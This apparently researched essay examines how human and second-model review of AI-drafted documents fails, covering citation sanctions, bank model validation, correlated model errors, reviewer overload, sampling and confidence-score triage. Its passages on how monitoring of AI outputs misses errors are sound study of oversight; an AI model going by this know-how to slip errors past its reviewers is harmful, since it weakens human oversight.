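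Knowing the risk did not always prevent errors either. Before the Illinois decision, the partner who used ChatGPT had published on the dangers of unverified AI, and another court had sanctioned her over at least 12 invalid citations. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the lawyer asked the chatbot to correct them and then filed the brief without reviewing it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

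Defenders of sanctions can reply that the counts don't measure deterrence. Lawyers' use of AI has presumably grown a great deal since 2023, so the number of cases could rise even if the error rate fell. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors or how many errors went unnoticed. Decisions also lag behind the conduct they punish. The Delaware ruling of November 2026, for example, concerned a brief from the previous year. The number of cases worldwide also fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Keckley (2026) in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*. It is unclear whether sanctions caused the fall, since better tools or automated citation checkers could also have contributed.

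Another reply is that the penalties have been too small or the duty too vague. The median penalty of $3,000 is modest for a busy lawyer, although the client in *Flycatcher* lost its whole case. Courts have also begun to specify what must be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one US state now requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer there could no longer say, as lead counsel did in Illinois, that he had not considered checking the cases part of his review.

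Even a specific statement can be false. In April 2026 a New York magistrate judge fined the lawyer Tricia Lindsay $2,500 over two briefs with invented citations. She had sworn that she manually checked citations against legal databases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026), the judge called this "obviously false" for the briefs in question, because any such check would have exposed the fakes at once. He could be certain because anyone with access to a legal database can look up whether a cited case exists.

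In a lawsuit, the other side also has every reason to look for mistakes, which is an advantage most projects lack. In Illinois, opposing counsel reported that a key case seemed to have come "out of thin-air". When a cost forecast reaches the trust's board, nobody has the same reason to look for mistakes, because the sponsor wants the building and the consultant wants the next commission. If the consultant's surveyor signs the forecast without testing it, the error may surface only years later as an overspend, which by then can be blamed on rising steel prices and late design changes.

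## The view that someone independent should check

Supporters of independent checking say that whoever produced an AI output, or stands to gain from it, should not be the last person to check it. A chartered surveyor at the trust's cost consultant may be well able to test the £48,316,200 forecast, but her employer wants further work from the trust. Supporters would add a check by someone who loses nothing if the forecast is wrong.

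Self-interest can distort a review even when everyone is honest. People who use a model are less likely to challenge results that favour them, according to the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, adopted in 2017. Suppose the trust's forecast contains two errors that cancel out, one that adds £3 million and one that leaves out £3 million. A sponsor who needs a lower figure may look for the first error but not the second. Her correction would be right, but it would leave the forecast £3 million too low.

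### Independent checks in projects

The PMO is usually the closest thing to an independent reviewer. It sees reports from many projects, so it can compare an AI-drafted schedule with what happened on earlier projects. If a hospital trust's last six ward refits all finished at least a month late, the PMO can ask why the new schedule has no slack. But a PMO often answers to the managers whose work it reviews, and it may check only that the schedule is complete and in the right format.

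In a gate review, people from outside the team read the main documents and interview staff, typically before a funder releases the money for the next stage. Where the reviewers only advise, as in UK government projects, the review has force only if the decision maker is willing to withhold the money. Gate reviews are also occasional, so if the reviewers examine the forecast in March and the team reruns the AI tool in May, the trust could sign a contract based on a figure that no reviewer has seen.

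External assurance reviewers, such as NISTA's, are the most distant from the team, but outsiders can still make the errors they are meant to catch. A 2025 Deloitte assurance report for the Australian government, for example, contained references invented by AI.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks have the most developed version of this idea. They use models, which are quantitative methods for turning data into estimates, to predict outcomes such as whether a borrower will repay. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these models. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7, calls for "effective challenge", or critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on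 incentives, competence and influence. A rival contractor might have the incentive and competence to find faults in the trust's forecast, but it would lack influence because the trust would have little reason to listen.

Under the 2011 guidance, people with no responsibility for building or using a model, and no stake in the result, generally validate it. They examine its design and data, monitor it in use and compare its estimates with actual outcomes. One such comparison, back-testing, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The trust's PMO could do something similar by running its forecasting tool on 20 finished hospital buildings that the developers had not used. If the final cost exceeded the forecast for 17 of them, the board would know that the tool tends to underestimate costs.

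This validation tests the tool, while a project reviewer usually tests one output. A tool that passed all 20 comparisons could still produce a bad forecast from a cost ledger that closed in June. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, which can stop a single output, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs. A project that relies on a forecasting tool needs both kinds of oversight.

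On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) introduces as SR 26-2. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but drops the expectation of a review at least once a year. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices. They now hold that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on the bank's organisational structure.

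The replacement does not cover the tools that draft most project documents. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new requirements, but that examiners may look for independent challenge, especially where an AI system is highly autonomous or its decisions have serious consequences. Projects can therefore take a well-tested description of independent review from banking, but not a binding rule for chatbots.

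### Layers of review in accounting firms

Accounting firms tend to add reviewers above the person who did the work. Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, an undated article online by December 2025, describes the practice at RSM, a large US firm. When an AI tool recommends compliance controls for a client, the person who used the tool reviews the recommendations first, then a senior colleague on the project, then a manager, director or partner. The firm adds tax experts for some papers on a client's tax position. Sergio de la Fe, who leads RSM's digital work, says the firm reviews work done without AI in the same way.

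The later reviewers have more experience and more authority to reject a draft, but they share the firm's interest in finishing the job, and each knows that someone has already passed the draft. The tax experts come closest to an independent check because they bring knowledge the others may lack. In the same article, David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, warns that people given a routine review task tend to "click and click" without thinking. If a partner does that, the third layer adds very little beyond a signature.

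### What a second reviewer adds

Simple arithmetic shows how much a second reviewer's value depends on independence. The figures below assume an AI-drafted document with 100 errors and use invented catch rates, not findings from the experiments on pairs of reviewers.

| Arrangement | First reviewer catches | Second reviewer catches, of what remains | Errors that slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | No second reviewer | 40 |
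| Two independent reviewers | 60% | 60% | 16 |
| The second relies on the first | 60% | 20% | 32 |
| Each relies on the other | 40% | 20% | 48 |

When two reviewers work independently, the first misses 40 of 100 errors and the second catches 24 of those, leaving 16. If the second reviewer skims because the first has already signed, she catches only 8 of the 40, leaving 32. The organisation then pays for two reviews but gets little more than the benefit of one. A third reviewer who also caught 20 per cent of the remaining errors would leave about 26, roughly the same as a single reviewer who caught 74 per cent of the original 100.

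The last row is the most worrying. If the first reviewer also relaxes, because she expects someone to catch whatever she misses, the pair lets through more errors than one careful person would alone. This is close to what happened in the Illinois court case, where a partner left a citation unchecked because she knew other partners would review the brief.

Even reviewers who never speak to each other can miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for anyone to see. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are easy and 50 are hard, and that each reviewer catches 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 60 per cent overall. Together they miss about 25 errors, instead of the 16 they would miss if all errors were equally hard to find. Nearly all of the 25 are hard ones, such as the missing patient move in the ward schedule. To find more of them,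 the second reviewer has to look in a different way.

### What independence requires

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies and found that writers on AI often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the work, what evidence they use and what authority they have to overrule it. An organisation that wants an independent check has to settle all three.

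Independence can start with reporting lines. The person who checks the cancer building forecast should not depend on the sponsor for her pay or next assignment, so she might report to the trust's finance director or audit committee. Separate reporting lines don't guarantee independent thinking, so the FDIC text judges independence "by actions and outcomes". It treats a record of models that changed after validation as evidence of the validators' influence. A trust could similarly ask how often its checker has had a forecast changed. If that has never happened, the checks are weak unless the forecasts are excellent.

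The checker also needs the source data. For this forecast, that means the current ledger, the drawings and the subcontractors' original quotations, rather than an AI summary of the quotations.

The independent reviewer should use a different method from the AI tool's. If the tool based its figure on the cost of past buildings, she could measure the main quantities from the drawings and price them at current rates. She should do this before she sees the tool's answer, because seeing a figure of £48,316,200 could pull her own estimate towards it. A close match is reassuring but not conclusive, since both estimates might rest on the same out-of-date steel price.

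Finally, she needs the power to stop the output, or at least to take her objection directly to someone who can. Under the 2011 banking guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it has resolved them, except under very tight constraints. An equivalent rule for the trust would keep the forecast off the board's agenda until she has passed it. If the trust prefers to leave that decision to the board, as UK gate reviews do, the board should receive her findings in her own words, not the sponsor's summary.

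### Whether a second AI model counts

A second AI model is cheap and fast, and it has no career to protect, but its value as an independent checker depends largely on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On a larger leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had built them. The models studied are now old, but this last finding gives little reason to expect newer ones to err more independently.

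*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A team therefore has good reason to call in a person when models disagree, but the models' agreement is a poor reason to skip that check.

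These percentages overstate the problem in one respect, because they leave out the cases where the second model gets the answer right. Suppose the first model makes 100 errors and the second gets 50 of the same questions wrong, 30 of them with identical answers. They would agree on 30 wrong answers, and their disagreement would expose the other 70. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring identical wrong answers as a share of all cases where at least one model is wrong. An organisation choosing a second model could calculate that share on its own past documents.

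Reviewing a document differs from answering multiple-choice questions, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested it more directly. Song planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found a combined 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7 per cent, which still left more than four in ten undetected. This mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the stronger of the outside models, so the gain may have come from the second reviewer's capability rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and none of the documents was a schedule or a cost forecast.

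A second model is more useful when it compares the output with outside evidence. If it is asked only whether a flood statement seems sound, it may accept the 2019 drainage survey that the first model invented. With access to the trust's document store, it can report that no such survey is there. A person still has to act on what it finds, because the model can't hold back the filing on its own authority or answer for it afterwards.

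### The cost of an outsider

Independent review takes time, and projects rarely have much to spare. If an outside estimator needs a fortnight, a steel supplier's quotation may expire before she reports. An outside reviewer also knows less about the project than the people she is checking. For example, a ward's head nurse knows that two patients can't share a room or that the lift is too small for a bed, but nobody may think to tell the reviewer.

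Supporters can combine independence with inside knowledge. Banks may let a model's developers and users do some of the validation, provided an independent party reviews their work critically and runs further tests. The head nurse could check the ward schedule first, and an outsider could then examine both the schedule and her comments. Outsiders also bring knowledge that a team may lack. A reviewer who has seen ten ward refits, including one where nobody asked where the patients would go, is likely to ask that question.

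A more serious criticism is that independent reviewers often check the process and not the content. They can confirm that the team has a risk register, that the forecast has a version number and that someone approved it, without learning whether £48 million is a plausible price. Sometimes checking the process is their job. Under the 2026 banking guidance, internal auditors assess whether a bank's validation is rigorous and generally do not repeat it. But a board can mistake a clean audit of the process for proof that the figure is right. The trust can reduce this risk by writing tests of content into the reviewer's terms, such as tracing the ten largest costs to their quotations and producing a separate estimate.

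Independent review of everything would still cost too much, and most supporters would reserve it for commitments that are hard to reverse. The OCC's framework supports this approach. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (the title uses the US administration's current term for AI) explains that human involvement should depend more on an action's consequences, the system's autonomy and whether anyone can undo the action than on how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need closer control than an advanced model that only drafts internal notes.

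For the trust, signing the construction contract and filing the flood statement would qualify. So would closing the old cancer unit, because its staff may have left by the time anyone finds a mistake in the plan. A draft agenda or a schedule that the planner can correct next week would not.

Small, reversible decisions can add up to an irreversible one. Suppose the team uses an AI forecast each month to decide which orders to place, and each order is small enough to cancel. After a year the trust may have bought so much steel that it has little choice but to build, yet no single month's forecast would have seemed important enough for an outsider to check.

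## The view that reviewing every output cannot work

Critics of human review argue that AI tools produce documents faster than people can check them, so a duty to review everything ends with people approving work they haven't examined. Making reviewers accountable, licensed or independent does not give them more time. Most of these critics still want people to oversee AI, but they object to leaving the job to whoever comes last in the process. They would put the first duty on the organisation that chooses the tool, the volume of output and the deadlines.

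### Forty hours of checking in ten

Suppose the hospital trust's PMO uses an AI tool to write 120 status reports a week. Checking one against the schedule, the cost ledger and the risk register takes 20 minutes, so checking all 120 takes 40 hours. The trust has given the job to an analyst who has 10 hours a week for it, which leaves her five minutes for each report.

She could check 30 reports properly and leave 90 unread, or she could skim all 120 in about five minutes each, which is enough time to read a report but probably not to open the ledger. Neither choice meets the trust's rule that a person must review every report, but only the first leaves a visible gap, because if she skims, the log will show 120 approvals.

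The trust could add three more analysts with the same hours, cut the number of reports to 30, or make each check faster, perhaps by having the tool link every figure to its ledger entry. The analyst can't make any of these decisions herself.

### What happened at one software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose developers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before the changes join the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per person within twelve months. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

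The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
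| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares apply to the same periods, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose much faster, from 11 to about 99.

Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that much of the earlier review had added little. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, and so rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

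Evidence on how often people review AI-written code in open-source projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of the pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular projects, although someone may have looked at them without recording it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the AI projects of 224 organisations and found that AI-written changes were less likely than other changes to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people may account for much of it.

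In both software and project review, managers can raise the volume of work without adding reviewers, and a reviewer can approve something without examining it. But automated tests catch many faults in code, and a software team can usually undo a bad change. The trust can't test a schedule by running it, and it can't easily take back a filing. The finding that human attention declined is therefore likely to apply to projects better than the finding that quality measures held steady. The researchers could count approvals without comments because software teams log every review, but few projects could produce similar figures.

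### Skills that fade with use

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI takes skills and attention that long use of AI wears away. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Giving reviewers more hours would not solve this problem.

Their argument builds on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. But the operator still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. A planner who has let a tool draft every schedule for three years may no longer think through where patients go when a ward closes, so she is less likely to notice that the AI-drafted schedule omits the move.

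Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make the tools worse. Developers often treat people's approvals as a sign that a system is working well. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later reviews even weaker.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an AI agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The authors agree that these would help, but point out that a reviewer needs the same fading skills to use an explanation.

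Their position paper on AI agents includes no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence it cites is preliminary, such as developers' accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The evidence makes it plausible that project reviewers would lose skill, but doesn't show how fast or how much. It is easier to confirm the paper's practical complaint that providers tell users to double-check outputs but give them few means of doing so. The paper recommends that developers build tools that support careful review, and that employers protect reviewers' skills and attention and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

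### Blame without control

A review duty can also give the organisation someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced that term for cases where people may hold someone responsible who had limited control over an automated system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers.

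*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of an Uber automated driving system that failed to recognise a person with a bicycle in 2018 and killed them. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The paper argues that "human-in-the-loop" now similarly shifts liability for AI to users and contractors, while providers disclaim responsibility for harm.

Suppose one of the trust's 120 reports says a supplier has delivered a radiotherapy machine that is still in the factory, and the trust pays for it. The investigators find the analyst's approval in the log. The trust can now truthfully say that its process included human review and that the reviewer missed the error, even though it gave her five minutes and no delivery records.

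The crumple zone idea does not excuse every reviewer who makes a mistake. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) illustrates it with an operator who takes the blame for approving a triage category they "had no means to check". But the lawyer in *Flycatcher* could have looked up the 14 invented cases in a legal database. Before blaming a reviewer, an organisation should therefore ask whether she had the time, evidence and knowledge to find the error, and whether she could have refused to approve the document.

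### How a reviewer can make a bad tool acceptable

Green (2022) argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. People often can't do the oversight that policies expect of them, and the promise of a human reviewer makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool. He writes that such policies provide "a false sense of security" and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. He also points to workload. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says the people who oversee automated bans of Gmail accounts have a tight schedule and "many cases to review".

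Suppose the trust's board worries that its new forecasting tool is often wrong, and the vendor replies that a cost engineer will review every forecast. Because of that assurance, the board may approve a tool it would otherwise have rejected, even if nobody has tested whether an engineer can spot the tool's errors.

Green would require agencies to justify a tool in two stages before they use it. First, the agency would show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. It would then have to win approval through a democratic public review. This second stage transfers poorly to most project tools because a project board is no substitute for the public. The first stage transfers well, since the trust could give its engineers 20 old forecasts with known errors and see how many of the errors they find before it relies on them to catch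 new ones.

### Limiting what enters review

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) says real review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. The trust's 120 status reports need 20 minutes each, or 2,400 minutes in total, but the reviewers have only 600.

Hiring more reviewers helps less than it seems to if the volume of work keeps growing. Naito shows that a workload that grows by a constant percentage each year eventually overtakes a capacity that grows by a constant amount. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays the overload by only 2.6 years. More accurate tools may not help either. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, but harmful approvals still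 rise by half.

His main remedies are to limit how many items each person can submit and to cap the hours reviewers spend. Work above the cap waits in a queue, so the overload becomes a delay that managers have to deal with. He would also penalize unusually long or complex submissions, scoring them by features a computer can count, such as pages and references.

No institution has tried the full design. In Naito's simulation, it postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone, but he assumed the input ranges. The advantage mostly disappeared if submitters learned to get round the scoring within about six years.

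Naito also limits his argument to places where anyone can submit material, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. A planning authority that receives AI-drafted flood statements from many developers is in a similar position. The trust's PMO is not, because the trust decides how many status reports to produce. It can solve its problem more simply by asking which of the 120 reports anyone uses and dropping the rest.

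### The organisation's share of the duty

These criticisms all concern decisions the organisation makes before the reviewer opens a document. The organisation chooses the tool, decides how much the tool will produce and sets the time for checking, so it should have to show that the review it requires is possible.

A duty assigned to "the organisation" risks belonging to nobody in particular, which is the problem the single accountable owner was meant to solve. The trust can avoid this by naming the person who must do the capacity sum. For example, it could require the head of the PMO to record the expected number of reports, the minutes per check and the reviewers' hours before the reporting tool goes live. If the reviewers have too few hours to check every report, she would have to reduce the volume, find more hours or state which reports will go out unchecked.

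Even with only five minutes, the reviewer still has a duty to record accurately what she did. She should not record that she compared a report with the ledger when she didn't, and she should tell the head of the PMO that she needs more time for reviews.

### Sorting and sampling

Defenders of human review can accept the arithmetic and still deny that review is hopeless. They propose checking every output that matters and a random sample of the rest.

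Suppose 12 of the 120 weekly reports support a decision, such as releasing a payment or moving an opening date. The analyst can check all 12 in four hours. In her remaining six hours she can check 18 of the other 108. She should sort the reports by what people will use them for, because she can do that without reading them. A report of "no change" may look harmless and still be wrong, so it belongs among the 12 if a payment depends on it.

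RICS similarly allows random sampling where a firm automates outputs or produces them in high volume. Pullinger and Rowlands say it is generally "neither necessary nor proportionate" to examine each of these outputs. The firm must instead check random "dip samples" at regular intervals. It also needs a written policy on how human judgement will interact with its AI systems, and the standard gives regular monitoring and dip samples as examples of this interaction.

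The standard doesn't specify how many outputs to sample, how often, or what to do after finding an error. A firm that checked two outputs a year could claim to be sampling at regular intervals. The rule also depends on automation and volume, not on how much each output matters. A firm that automated 500 valuations could rely on sampling for all of them, so the one that supports a £40 million loan might never be checked. Since the firm remains accountable for each valuation, it would be wise to check that one in full.

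### How large a sample has to be

The size of a useful sample depends on how often the tool makes errors and how often the reviewer notices them. Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error, d the reviewer's chance of catching an error in an output she checks, and n the number of outputs she checks.

For any one output, the chance that it contains an error and she catches it is p × d. The chance that she finds nothing in that output is 1 − pd, and the chance that she finds nothing in n outputs is (1 − pd)^n. The chance that she finds at least one error is therefore:

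1 − (1 − pd)^n

If 5 per cent of outputs contain an error and the reviewer never misses one, she needs to check 59 outputs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. If she catches 60 per cent of errors, she needs to check 99. The table gives the sample needed for the same chance in other cases.

| Share of outputs with an error | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 20% |
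|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 1,497 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 10% | 29 | 49 | 149 |

These catch rates are illustrative, and experiments on human reviewers give a better idea of the real ones. The organisation needs some estimate of the catch rate, because a clean sample means little without one. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, finding none in 99 reports suggests that fewer than 5 per cent contain errors. If she catches only 20 per cent, the same result would not be surprising even if one report in ten were wrong.

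If the trust's analyst checked 18 routine reports a week, she would reach her 99th in the sixth week. In any one week, she would have a 42 per cent chance of finding an error. By the end of the sixth week, the tool would have produced 648 routine reports, about 32 of them with errors, and she would have caught about three.

Sampling is therefore a poor way of removing errors. If she spent her six hours skimming all 108 routine reports instead, she would need to notice only one error in ten to catch as many as she does by sampling. The advantage of sampling is that the trust can learn how reliable the tool is. Eighteen full checks against the ledger give a fair estimate of how often the reports are wrong, while 108 skims that find no errors could mean either that the reports are good or that skimming doesn't catch the errors.

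The information is useful only if the trust acts on it. Many AI errors share a cause, so one error found in a sample can lead to 30 corrections. For example, if the analyst finds a report based on last month's ledger, the PMO can find and correct every other report that used it.

The formula assumes that errors fall randomly across the outputs, so it can also fail when errors share a cause. If all the errors come from one contractor's data, a sample that misses that contractor will contain no errors. The analyst can reduce this risk by drawing some reports from every contractor. She should also choose the reports at random after the tool has finished, so that nobody can take special care over the ones she will check.

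### Why a sample cannot clear the flood statement

Sampling estimates the error rate across many outputs, but the trust's flood statement is a single document. If the trust sampled one filing in six, there would be a five in six chance that nobody checked the statement. Even if a perfect reviewer had found no errors in 59 earlier filings, the trust could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 5 per cent. That might be good enough for a routine status report, which someone can correct next week, but it is a poor basis for filing a flood statement.

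The earlier filings may not be a fair guide. If most were short letters, their clean record would be weak evidence that a technical statement with calculations and sources is correct. Someone has to look for the 2019 survey that the statement cites.

### Sending reviewers only the doubtful outputs

Another way to save time is to use the tool to select what people review. Many AI systems can give each output a confidence score. The organisation sets a threshold, and people review only the outputs that score below it. This works if most of the tool's errors are in low-scoring outputs.

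In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested one such rule. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations that differed in details such as the instructions and examples. Measured against human coders' labels, the configurations were almost equally accurate, at between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent. But a rule that sent any output scoring below 0.99 to a person flagged between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs, depending on the configuration.

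Even the most accurate configuration disagreed with the human coders on almost 30 per cent of the questions. At the lowest figure, the rule flags only 0.9 per cent of outputs. Even if all of those are wrong, nearly 29 per cent of all outputs are errors that no reviewer will see. A manager who looked only at the short review queue might conclude that the tool was doing well.

Part of the problem was the scores, which came from the probability the model assigned to one small piece of its output. In some configurations, that piece could come before the final answer. Yorke does not treat the scores as the probability that an answer is correct. A better score might send more of the errors to reviewers, but an organisation would have to test this on its own documents.

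Agreement between configurations, like agreement between different models, was not a safe filter. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. Mistakes by the human coders are unlikely to explain all 191. Keeping only the questions on which every configuration agreed raised the measured accuracy of Yorke's main configuration from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, but it corrected no labels, and about a fifth of the remaining labels still differed from the human ones.

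A project tool can also give a wrong figure a high confidence score. The trust's forecasting tool could do this with a figure based on the out-of-date cost ledger, because nothing in the ledger shows that prices have since risen. The trust can still use low scores to find extra reports for the analyst to check, but it should also sample the high-scoring ones, and a person should check the cancer building forecast whatever its score.

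## Whether reviewers catch AI errors, and what naming them changes

Anyone who relies on a reviewer assumes she will notice a fair share of the errors. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, first with automated warning systems in simulated cockpits and more recently with chatbots. None of the experiments described here used a project schedule, a cost forecast or a business case, so they are better evidence of what makes people check more or less carefully than of how many errors a PMO would catch.

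### When the chatbot is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

Some participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong.

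Participants consulted the assistant on just over half the questions. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they rejected that answer only 20.2 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out one's own. Having the assistant also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, and participants who got more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

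In the second experiment, some participants had a time limit. In the third, some were paid for correct answers and told after each question whether they were right.

| Experiment | Condition | Wrong answers that people asked for but did not follow |
|---|---|---|
| First (359 people) | Standard | 20% |
| Second (485 people) | No time limit | 25% |
| Second | 30 seconds per question | 28% |
| Third (450 people) | No payment or feedback | 20% |
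| Third | Payment and immediate feedback | 42% |

The time limit hardly changed how often people followed a wrong answer, but it made them worse at finding the right one. Across all three experiments, people rejected the assistant's wrong answer and gave the correct one in 19.7 per cent of cases. Under the time limit they did so in 6.2 per cent, although part of the difference may come from counting unanswered questions as wrong. The PMO analyst with five minutes for each status report might likewise doubt a figure but not have time to find the correct one.

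Payment and feedback together roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. People also followed correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. But they still got only 45.5 per cent of questions right when the assistant was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent on a question they answered without it. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback helped more. Project reviewers seldom get prompt feedback. For example, the hospital trust won't learn the true cost of its cancer building until the building is finished.

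### What the puzzles leave out

The 20 per cent figure probably exaggerates the assistant's influence. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, so some people who appeared to follow it would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure of the harm, and it is still large.

The experiment also doesn't measure the accuracy of current tools, because the researchers chose when GPT-4o would be wrong. Error rates from older models don't apply to newer ones anyway. Reviewers today may see wrong answers much less often than these participants did, which could change how hard they look for errors.

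The largest difference from project work is that participants had to rely on their own reasoning. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) excluded someone from its pilot for consulting other sources. The remaining students in the pilot got 47 per cent of the two-choice questions right, about the same as guessing. These rules make sense in a study of reasoning, but they prohibit a project reviewer's most important task, checking an output against the ledger, the drawings or the 2019 survey. The results therefore apply best to a reviewer who only reads the output.

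A reviewer who cannot find the evidence should say so, but AI advice may make them less willing to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. For the trust's flood statement, "I can't find this survey" would be a more useful finding than a guess about whether 340 litres a second sounds right.

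An experiment with management consultants comes closer to project work. Lijo (2026) reports in *Counting the Bandages* that researchers deliberately chose a business task just beyond what an AI model did well, then gave the model to some of the consultants. Those consultants finished faster than colleagues without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much. Lijo points out that they may also have decided that careful checking wasn't worth the effort in an experiment, where a mistake would have few consequences for them.

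### What experts notice

Experts can often tell good AI judgments from bad ones when the evidence is in front of them. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recruited 12 people with degrees and teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten criteria. They first rated the videos alone, then saw scores and reasons from an AI system built on Google's gemini-3-flash and could revise their ratings.

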